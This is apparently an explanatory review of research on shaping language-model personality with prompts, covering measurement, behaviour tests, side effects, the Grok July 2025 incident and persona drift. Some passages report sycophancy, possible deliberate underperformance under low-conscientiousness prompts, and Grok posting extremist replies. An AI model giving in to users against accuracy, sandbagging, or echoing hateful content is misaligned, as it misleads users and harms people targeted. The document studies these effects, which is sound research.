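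The prompt defines the trait, lists its adjectives for each level, and states which level applies. The model then answers questions about behaviour, such as how often it cheers people up. The questions cover five aspects of intensity: frequency, depth, threshold, effort and willingness. The researchers set each of the sixteen traits to levels 1, 3 and 5, and at each setting they measured all sixteen traits, asking about three behaviours for each aspect. That makes 16 × 3 × 16 × 5 × 3 = 11,520 questions per model.

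On GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the targeted traits generally scored well below the baseline at level 1, near it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. The paper presents this as a stark improvement on P².

However, the SAC test was much easier. The prompt tells the model to operate at, say, level 5 of warmth, then asks it to answer a question about warmth with a number from 1 to 5. A model could get a perfect result by repeating the number. The P² test used a questionnaire of agree–disagree statements, and the prompt was a short portrait with no number to copy. A fair comparison would use the same questionnaire for both methods.

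The two questionnaires do not seem to measure the same thing, even without a personality prompt. GPT-4o scored 2.00 for anxiety on the agree–disagree version and 3.80 on the SAC version, and Gemini scored 1.70 and 3.80.

Traits that the prompt did not target also changed, mostly in plausible directions. When warmth increased, reserve and distrust decreased, and when dutifulness increased, so did orderliness. The paper presents this as evidence that the models have internalised coherent personality structures. But the prompt says that adjusting one trait "may affect other traits differently, depending on their nature", which gives the model a hint to infer what else should change. The results therefore show that the models have learned which traits go together, but not that the traits would change together without the hint.

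### Numbers in the prompt

The most direct way to set a trait's level is to write it as a number. Cho and Cheong (2025) do this in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* with a method called Big5-Scaler. The short prompt has two sentences per trait, such as "People with high openness score are imaginative, curious, and creative" and "Your openness score is 70 out of 100". A longer version does the same for the 30 narrower facets of the Big Five, and a third combines the two. The maximum score can be 10, 25, 50 or 100.

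To test whether higher numbers produced higher scores, the researchers varied one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 and held the other four at 50. They tested Llama 3 8B, a Mistral model and Phi-4 14B on two questionnaires. Most correlations between the assigned and measured levels were above 0.85. Llama had the lowest correlations, at −0.24 for openness with the short prompt on the IPIP-NEO-120 and 0.03 for conscientiousness with the facet prompt.

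Here too, a high correlation may show only that the model moved the trait in the right direction. A model that treated every number below 50 as "low" and every other number as "high" would have a correlation of 0.87 on this test. With the short prompt, Phi-4 reached 0.94 to 0.99 on the IPIP-NEO-120, so it must have made finer distinctions than high and low.

In a second test, which measured accuracy, Cho and Cheong gave 50 simulated agents random scores on all five traits. They converted the questionnaire results to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated the root mean squared error, a typical distance between assigned and measured scores. Phi-4 with the short prompt and a scale of 10 had the lowest average error, 20.9 points. Llama's error was between 29.6 and 32.6 points for every prompt and scale.

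These errors are large. If the assigned scores were spread evenly, a model that ignored the prompt and always scored 50 would have an error of roughly 30 points, and so would one that only turned each trait fully on or off. By this standard, Llama's prompts achieved no useful precision, even though most of its correlations look good.

The extra detail in the facet prompt raised Phi-4's error from 20.9 to 29.4. Cho and Cheong recommend short prompts and a scale of 10. The evidence for the scale is weaker, because Phi-4 did nearly as well with a scale of 50 (21.5) as with 10, and worse with 25 (24.4).

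The researchers also tried to copy real people's personalities by putting seventeen graduate students' IPIP-NEO-120 scores into the prompts. The agents' scores differed from the students' by about 1.8 on average, hardly better than the error of about 2.0 that Cho and Cheong expected from random scores.

Big5-Scaler beat P² on Alpaca 7B when the target was set to 100 out of 100. Its short prompt scored between 4.03 and 4.37 on four of the traits, while P² scored between 3.37 and 3.86. But in this test P² fell below the neutral baseline on four of the five traits, while Jiang and colleagues had found that it raised all five on the same model. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile because the new test used the error-prone thousand-item version of the MPI, and Alpaca's baseline answers were less consistent than in the original study.

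Both methods failed on neuroticism. Telling Alpaca that its neuroticism was 100 out of 100 lowered the score from 3.01 to 2.73. Cho and Cheong suspect safety training, but this is doubtful because Alpaca was fine-tuned only on 52,000 examples of following instructions. By contrast, in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), specifying a trait in the prompt raised its expression in dialogue most clearly for openness and neuroticism. The effect was smaller for conscientiousness and agreeableness, perhaps because models score high on them by default.

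Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested Big5-Scaler again on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B. Two agents with random trait scores talked for ten turns about a topic chosen to bring out one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Three language models then judged which agent had more of that trait. They were right 63.7% of the time for Llama, 65.3% for Gemma and 51.3% for OLMo, where guessing would give 50%. Human judges were right 73.3% of the time on Llama's dialogues. Two random scores are often close together, so perfect accuracy is not a reasonable target, but the model judges did little better than guessing on OLMo's agents even though they only had to rank them.

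None of these prompts guarantees that a request for 70 will produce a score of 70. Cho and colleagues train a model to follow numerical targets. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly a trait appears at several strengths of activation steering and choose the strength that matches the request. A developer could do the same with prompts by measuring a model's score at each of the nine levels and using the level that comes closest to the target.

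## Whether induced traits reach behaviour

Personality prompts and questionnaire items overlap in meaning, so a high score may only show that the model repeats its prompt. A model prompted with "You are talkative" can rate itself as talkative and still write the same short, reserved replies as before.

Three kinds of evidence help to show whether a prompt has done more than that:

- Self-description: the model's answers to questions about what it is like, including all questionnaire scores.
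- Style: the vocabulary, tone and subject matter of what the model writes, such as an essay or a social media post.
- Choice: the model's decisions in tasks that never mention the trait, such as whether it abandons an answer when a user disagrees.

The human ratings of GPT-3.5's essays were evidence about writing style. TRAIT comes closer to testing choices because its items describe everyday situations, but the model only picks the action it would take and doesn't carry it out.

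A prompt that affects a model's style won't necessarily affect its choices, or vice versa. Style may be all that matters for a chatbot that entertains people, but choices matter more for an agent that negotiates or spends money. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which persona prompts explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers about themselves, but had only a limited effect on how models labelled text.

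### Personality in status updates

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether induced traits affect writing style, using the 2,250 prompts from their nine-level experiment. They replaced the questionnaire with a request for 20 Facebook status updates on topics such as work, family and romantic life, and used the largest model they had from each of four families. They aimed for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM 540B and 1.125 million from each of the other three models.

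A separate program, Apply Magic Sauce, then estimated the Big Five traits from the posts. It was trained on a dataset of people's status updates that was never public, so the dataset could not have been in the language models' training data. The table shows the rank correlation between the requested level of each trait and the level the program estimated.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
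|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The prompts clearly changed what the models wrote. The program's scores also agreed with the models' questionnaire scores under the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire accurately predicts the personality a model shows in other tasks.

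The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. A person's questionnaire answers and posts are linked only through the person, whereas the model's answers and posts both follow a prompt with the same adjectives. If they follow it independently of each other, the correlation between them should be roughly

$$r_{\text{questionnaire, text}} \approx \rho_{\text{level, questionnaire}} \times \rho_{\text{level, text}}$$

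For GPT-4o, this gives 0.97 × 0.82, or about 0.8, and for Mixtral 0.90 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The calculation is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation, but it suggests that the shared prompt alone could produce an average of 0.67. The prompts also pushed traits to extremes that few people reach, which tends to raise correlations.

Emotional vocabulary could account for much of the result on neuroticism. Common words in Flan-PaLM's posts included "happy", "relaxing" and "wonderful" at the lowest level of neuroticism, and "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" at the highest. Posts with low agreeableness contained more swearing. The researchers printed samples chosen for their high scores from the program, and one of them is the text that repeats "I hate people", so repeating one hostile phrase seems to be enough for an extreme score.

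Emotional words less obviously explain the results for conscientiousness, where the correlations were still between 0.68 and 0.81. In the printed samples, the careless character wakes from a four-hour nap, plays video games and needs a job, while the careful one has planned the year's finances and thinks about work on a camping trip. The models must have generated these habits from adjectives such as "lazy" and "hardworking". But the careless character also swears and gets drunk, so the program's scores may reflect the language more than the habits. Deleting the emotional words from the posts and scoring them again could test this.

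Some of the content came straight from the prompt. The prompt for low openness includes the phrase "extremely socially conservative", and the resulting posts expressed conservative political views, though the researchers suspect a bias in the training data.

The request also required each update to "reflect the person's character and description". The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can portray a trait on demand in a single reply, but it does not test what they do when not asked to portray one. The abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, is suitably cautious and refers to the "style" in which models respond. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García goes further, saying the method can test how well an evaluation predicts "behaviour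 in the real world".

### Moral dilemmas and a card game

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested the choices made by twelve instruction-tuned models, ranging from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The researchers first compared the questionnaire scores of models without personality prompts with their risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion) and two measures of honesty about confidence. For most pairs of trait and task, they took the expected direction from research on people. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The clearest exception was Qwen3 235B, for which 82% of all associations had the expected direction.

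The researchers then added persona prompts for agreeableness and for self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Each prompt listed three adjectives in one of three templates, as in "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". The adjectives for self-regulation included "disciplined", "persistent" and "goal-oriented". None of the prompts used portraits in the style of P².

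The agreeableness task was a series of moral dilemmas. The model answered each one yes or no, then saw it again with a user who preferred the opposite answer. The sycophancy score measures how often the model changed its answer. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the agreeable persona should have raised this score.

The researchers tested self-regulation with a text version of the Columbia Card Task, a psychological test of risk-taking. The game starts with 32 cards face down. Good cards add points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model had to choose in advance how many cards to turn over, and the researchers expected a disciplined persona to choose fewer.

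Han and colleagues measured how well each score revealed whether the prompt had contained a persona. They used logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x + \text{controls}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the persona was present, and *x* is the score in standard deviations. The controls are the model, the temperature and the prompt variant. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by *e*^*β*, so if *β* is zero, the score doesn't help predict the persona. The table gives the range over the three templates.

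| Persona | Score | *β* | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness questionnaire | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeableness | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulation | Self-regulation questionnaire | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulation | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

If the odds that a model was given a persona start out even, an agreeableness score one standard deviation above average raises the probability to at least 97%, but a sycophancy score equally far above average raises it to at most 58%. The effect on sycophancy ranged from not significant to highly significant (*p* < 0.001), so some wordings did change behaviour a little. None of the card game results was significant.

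The questionnaire figures come from regressions that included all six trait scores together, while each behaviour had its own regression. The two sets of figures are therefore not exactly comparable, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Did the tasks measure the traits?

These results would mean little if the tasks were poor measures of agreeableness and self-regulation. The card game is open to this objection because the prompt tells the model to maximise its points, and there is a best way to do that whatever the player's personality. Suppose there are *G* good cards worth *g* points each and *B* bad cards that cost *L* points each. After *k* good cards, turning over another one pays on average only if

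$$(G-k)\,g > B\,L$$

With 29 good cards that each gain 10 points and 3 bad cards that each lose 50, turning over another card raises the expected score as long as more than 15 good cards remain, so the best choice is to turn over 14. A disciplined player might work this out and turn over more cards than a cautious one. If a model chooses the same number with and without the persona, it may just be calculating the best answer each time.

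The dilemmas have a similar problem, because an agreeable character might give in to keep the peace, while a compassionate one might defend the answer that seems kinder. Most instruction-tuned models are also agreeable by default, so the persona was meant to strengthen a trait they already had. Comparing an agreeable persona with a disagreeable one would have been a stronger test. In Keluskar and colleagues' software teams, harsh adjectives for low agreeableness greatly changed how agents received each other's suggestions.

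Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questionnaires about the specific behaviour. These questionnaires follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that a person's intention to perform an action predicts it best. One item reads "I intend to flip cards carefully", while a typical Big Five item would be about general caution. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

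The experiment is the closest to a replication on newer models, although it comes from largely the same research group. Its eleven models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows the average correlation between self-description and behaviour on three of the four tasks, with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and in separate ones. None of these models had a persona.

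| Task | Specific questionnaire, same conversation | Specific questionnaire, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The Big Five correlations were no higher than 0.07 in either condition. In the same-conversation test, only 3 of 88 were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of the 3 were in the wrong direction.

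The objection about broad traits is therefore partly right. Models tend to act on a specific intention while it is still in their context. But on sycophancy, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, which suggests that the model was following its earlier answers rather than expressing a lasting tendency. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliable positive link across conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. Telling a model in the prompt to stand by its answers would probably work better than asking for low agreeableness.

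Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different character descriptions. These made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but no model gained a reliable link between self-description and behaviour. For honesty, the correlation between the two fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The characters differed in occupation and background as well as personality, so the experiment did not directly test trait prompts. It does show that a model can consistently describe itself as a particular character without making choices that match the description.

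### Predicting particular people

A description might change a model's choices without making them more like those of the person described. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They used Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants.

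The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to each response that a participant really made. Their measure, the negative log-likelihood, is

$$-\ln P(\text{response} \mid \text{transcript so far})$$

and lower values mean better predictions. They then put a short interview before the transcript, with questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. Where the data were available, the interview also covered clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results.

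The interview hardly improved predictions. Its effect (Cohen's *d*) ranged from −0.02 (slightly worse predictions) for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. By comparison, instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11 on average. The interview made as little difference in experiments on child development and ageing, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This result is weak evidence about whether trait prompts change choices. A transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, so a description may add little. Some tasks, such as judging whether "seaplane" is an English word, have little to do with personality. The interviews consisted largely of demographic facts, not trait adjectives or portraits. The result is still good evidence against assuming that a model given a profile can stand in for a particular person. Simulated groups may still be useful, since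 Binz and colleagues note that earlier studies found human-like responses at the population level.

### Side effects on accuracy and safety

Extreme trait prompts can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to personality. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues put trait descriptions in the system prompt and ran standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgement. The descriptions used adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues, with "extremely" before each one for the high and low levels.

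Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered test scores the most. On GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety-related tests and also fell substantially on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. High extraversion had little effect on general knowledge but reduced scores on a test of truthfulness by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3.

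These results count as changes in choice because a multiple-choice question about history does not mention carelessness. However, the models were prompted to respond "in a way that matches this description", which included "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless". A model that gave wrong answers could have been following that instruction well. Fitz and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the models underperformed without having lost any ability, though the user gets a wrong answer in either case.

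The smaller effects are harder to attribute to a trait. A prompt for medium agreeableness raised Llama 4's truthfulness score by 9.2 points, nearly as much as a prompt for high extraversion lowered Llama 3's score. Adding any description of a person may therefore move these scores by several points. The researchers also tested only one prompt format and acknowledge that minor changes in wording can cause large swings.

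The results probably differ from those in Han and colleagues' *The Personality Illusion* more because of the prompts than the models. That paper used three mild adjectives that fitted the models' default character. The prompt for low conscientiousness used ten extreme adjectives that contradicted that character, and several of them describe someone who does tasks badly. A developer who wants a relaxed, slightly chaotic character should therefore check that its answers are still accurate, even if the character sounds right.

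### Grok in July 2025

Instructions about manner have also changed a public chatbot's behaviour. In July 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to post extremist statements on the social network X, where it replies to users' posts. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on 7 July had mistakenly added old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours.

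In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI says it ran experiments on the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

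xAI also stated, in a passage that appears in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, a few sentences changed Grok's conduct without any retraining. The model's training still matters, because it determines how a model reacts to such sentences, and another model might have reacted less strongly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI took Grok offline for a time and removed the instructions.

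The case is weak evidence of how well trait prompts work, because none of the three lines names a Big Five trait and the diagnosis is xAI's own. It is better evidence that style and choice are hard to separate in practice. xAI found that the line about tone, a style instruction, led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

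## Stability across wording, conversations and models

A personality prompt should produce about the same profile when someone rewords a question, when the conversation gets long or when a new model replaces the old one. Early results raised doubts, since openness scores on GPT-3.5 differed by up to 0.58 points across five rewordings of one P² portrait. Later studies have tested all three changes on newer models, with many more repetitions.

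### Shuffled and reworded questionnaires

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a test called PERSIST. The researchers gave open models with 1 to 671 billion parameters the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 27 items on the Dark Triad, in 250 random orders. Another model wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked and improved. The team also added several personas and other variations, and collected over two million answers.

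The models usually answered one question at a time, with their earlier answers still in the context. Reordering the questions therefore changes the text before each one. Most of the tests used a temperature of zero, so the differences between runs came from the changed context rather than random token choices.

The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs, which would be zero for a perfectly stable model. The σ of Jiang and colleagues instead measures the spread of answers to different questions.

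Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Trait scores are steadier than single answers because they average several items. If the eight extraversion items varied independently, the standard deviation of the trait score would be

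$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.11$$

but it would stay at 0.3 if all eight moved together.

Model size may also improve stability less than it seems to. The larger models gave more extreme answers, which left less room for variation, and Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the models' apparent stability.

Paraphrasing the questions added variation beyond that from reordering, but only in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. Keeping earlier answers in the context made those four models more consistent but the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. The researchers also rewrote items that make little sense for a machine, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so unsuitable questions are not the main cause of the variation.

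Personas strongly changed the mean scores. A teacher persona raised desirable traits such as agreeableness, while two personas based on psychiatric diagnoses lowered them and raised undesirable ones. But personas did not reliably make the answers more consistent. A Buddhist monk persona significantly reduced variation, and a schizophrenia persona significantly increased it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may indicate a misaligned persona. A simpler explanation is that disorganised thinking is a symptom of schizophrenia, so a model that portrays the persona accurately should give inconsistent answers.

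### Reasoning before answering

In PERSIST, models usually answered less consistently when they reasoned before answering. Variation increased with reasoning effort in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning than without in Qwen3, DeepSeek and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. At the same time, most of the models with available data became more certain of each individual answer.

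These two results can both be true because the variation in an answer has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(a) = E\big[\text{Var}(a \mid r)\big] + \text{Var}\big(E[a \mid r]\big)$$

Here *a* is the answer and *r* is the reasoning that precedes it. The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the model has written its reasoning, and the second is the variation between lines of reasoning. Reasoning can reduce the first term and increase the second.

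Suppose a model is asked to rate how talkative it is. In two runs out of three, it reasons that a program has no social life and answers 3. In the third, it reasons that its replies are long and answers 5. It gives each answer with full confidence, but the standard deviation across runs is 0.94. Without reasoning, the same model might almost always answer 4.

Tosato and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but did not test it directly. They also ran the reasoning comparison at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at zero. Random token choices have many more chances to change the outcome in a long chain of reasoning than in a one-number answer. All these tests used the ordinary assistant persona, so they do not show whether reasoning makes a prompted personality less stable.

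*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) compared 17 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on six role-play benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks. It raised scores on the other two, including InCharacter, where a model plays a fictional character and takes a personality test as an interview. This does not conflict with the PERSIST result, because PERSIST measured only repeatability and InCharacter only accuracy. Reasoning may therefore bring a character's average score closer to the target while making single answers less repeatable.

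Feng and colleagues examined 50 cases per benchmark in which reasoning had lowered a small Qwen model's score, to find out why. They think the model split its attention between reasoning and playing the role, and that its replies drifted toward the formal, structured style of its reasoning. They also found that models trained specifically to reason, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were generally poor at role-play.

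Those models are now old, but later work has found similar problems. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that the built-in thinking mode of Qwen3 models gave little or no consistent benefit in simulating users, because the reasoning often consisted of generic justifications and shallow guesses. *Thinking in Character* (2025) attributes the difficulty to reasoning methods being designed for logical and factual tasks, and adapts them to role-play. But in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained to reason in character kept producing stock lines that could fit many characters, even as their reward scores rose.

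### What unstable scores mean for users

The variation in PERSIST is small compared with the effect of a strong prompt. A standard deviation of 0.3 is much smaller than the gap of almost 3 points between Li and colleagues' extravert portrait and its reverse, but much larger than the 0.04 points between the portrait and plain keywords. A single run of a questionnaire can therefore show that a prompt works, but seldom which of two good prompts works better. That comparison needs many runs with different orders and wordings.

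Tosato and colleagues go beyond their data when they warn that models may change their stance in the middle of therapy, teaching or financial advice. Users rarely ask a chatbot to rate itself on 71 statements in a row, and self-ratings can vary while behaviour stays the same, or the other way round. The researchers list the reliance on self-reports as a limitation.

### Predicting a persona's effect elsewhere

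Developers often reuse a prompt on a different model or edit its wording, and it would save work if earlier measurements still applied. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this with questions that have two possible answers, A and B. They define a persona effect as the change in the log odds of the answers when one attribute of the persona changes from *v*₂ to *v*₁:

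$$d = \ln\frac{P(A \mid v_1)}{P(B \mid v_1)} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid v_2)}{P(B \mid v_2)}$$

For example, suppose A is "take the job at the start-up" and B is "stay in the secure job". If a model chooses A with probability 0.8 when the persona likes risk, the log odds of A are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If it chooses A with probability 0.3 when the persona dislikes risk, they are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The persona effect is the difference, 2.23, so changing the persona from disliking risk to liking it multiplies the odds of A by about 9.

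Log odds reflect the size of an effect better than percentages do near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 points, but the second cuts the other answer from 10% to 1%. In log odds, the first rise is 0.36 and the second is 2.40.

The researchers tested 57 attributes, including demographics, values, psychological traits and daily habits, on seven pairs of open models. Each pair was a base model and a further-trained version of it. For each pair, they tried to predict the effects in the trained model by multiplying the effects in the base model by a number they call a gain. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

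Even a single gain for all attributes worked fairly well, scoring between about 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is a forecast that personas have no effect and 1 is a perfect forecast. Training therefore mostly strengthened or weakened effects that the base model already had, though not equally for all attributes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. Separate gains for each attribute and type of question improved the forecasts significantly for two of the seven pairs, and the larger improvement, for OLMo-3, was only 0.03.

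These finer patterns did not carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues used the separate gains from one pair to predict another, adjusting only their overall strength. In 40 of the 42 combinations, the predictions were worse than those from a single gain fitted to the new pair, and in 29 the loss was statistically significant. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but gave no significant improvement.

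Persona effects partly transferred between models. When the researchers predicted one model's effects directly from another's, the median score was 0.47. A prompt that makes one model more cautious will therefore often make another more cautious too, but the size of the effect is much harder to predict.

Rewording the prompt caused similar problems within a single model. After a change of wording, newly fitted gains outperformed the old ones in all six pairs tested. The old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of their shared average. With that average removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the sample questions in the prompt did less harm, and the old pattern was still useful in four of the six pairs.

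An attribute also had much less effect as part of a longer description. When the researchers put a single trait statement into a full character profile, or changed one field of the profile, the base models showed only 2 to 10% of the effect that the attribute had on its own. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, and the experiment cannot show whether the other details outweighed the trait or the length of the text weakened its effect. Still, "You are talkative" will probably have less effect in a two-page character sheet than as a one-line prompt.

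All these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. They only had to choose between A and B, and the researchers measured the probability of the first token, which can differ from what a model writes in a full answer. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) compared simulated people played by three larger models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With all three, a simulated person's professional group was strongly associated with their review priorities in clinical screening. But the comparison covered only a few selected findings, and models that agree on the direction of an effect may still disagree on its size.

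### How personas fade in long conversations

Questionnaires usually test a model right after the prompt, but a tutor or companion chatbot has to stay in character for much longer. Researchers call the gradual loss of an assigned character persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

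In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues followed seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The system prompt assigned one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat. The user interviewed the character in half of the dialogues and made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe, in the other half. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and gave the model the same tests each time, including a Big Five interview.

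As the dialogues went on, the models' Big Five scores moved away from those of the characters and toward those of the same model without a persona. The scores moved more in dialogues with ordinary requests. All the models drifted, though larger ones drifted less. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the default had fallen by 41%. Every dialogue fitted easily into the context window, so a lack of space does not explain the drift. However, more than 100 rounds is an extreme test, because almost no real conversation is that long.

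Behaviour can drift much sooner, even while questionnaire scores stay the same. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1, play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each student talked with a simulated friend about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the student filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms, and three other models rated the symptoms visible in the last three turns. Both scores ranged from 0 to 36.

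For students with strong symptoms, the questionnaire score changed by only 0.1 points over the conversation, but the observers' rating fell by 4.0. One reason, as *Stable Personas* (2026) notes, is that the model has the persona description in its context when it answers the questionnaire, while observers have to infer the symptoms from the conversation. A developer who checks for drift by asking the model about its personality may therefore miss it.

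The observers' rating may also have fallen simply because the student had fewer occasions to mention losing homework or daydreaming in class as the conversation moved on to other subjects. In a second version, fixed questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework, and the rating fell by only 0.1. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that such questions may bring out the behaviour they are meant to test. ADHD symptoms are not a Big Five trait, so a simulated student's extraversion might fade at a different rate.

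### Possible causes of drift

The most common explanation is that the persona prompt loses influence as the text after it grows. A language model weighs earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If every token had the same weight, a 200-token persona would get 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. Trained models do not spread their attention evenly, so the real decline is probably smaller.

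Dilution alone does not explain why the subject matters so much, because the persona hardly faded in the conversations with fixed questions, even though they also grew longer with every turn. If prompts work as evidence about who is speaking, so does every later message, and each subject may favour the characters who usually talk about it. A request for a recipe, for example, suits a helpful assistant better than a vampire. The default character also drifts. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness.

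*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) gave 13 models an instruction, such as to adopt a persona, and then inserted up to 50 replies, presented as the model's own, that followed a different pattern. The models' average rates of obeying the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, and general ability explained little of the difference. In a real conversation, a few replies in the model's default style could likewise become examples for it to continue. The experiment does not explain how a model begins to drift from a prompted persona, though, because the inserted replies contradicted the instruction from the start.

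Fine-tuning may also pull a model back toward agreeable and organised behaviour. That would affect an inattentive student or a rude character more than a kind character.

A persona can also disappear for technical reasons. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates long-running agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt but remains in the conversation. Developers of such agents should check that their software sends the persona with every request.

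### Does repeating the prompt help?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, again with simulated students who had ADHD symptoms. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played the students. In some conversations the model received the full persona description again, and in others it received a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. These messages came either on a fixed schedule or when the student's score had changed by more than a set amount.

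In the last condition, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, symptom by symptom, and wrote a short correction. The scores below show how four models rated the student's symptoms in the first and last four turns, on a scale from 0 to 54.

| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
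| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

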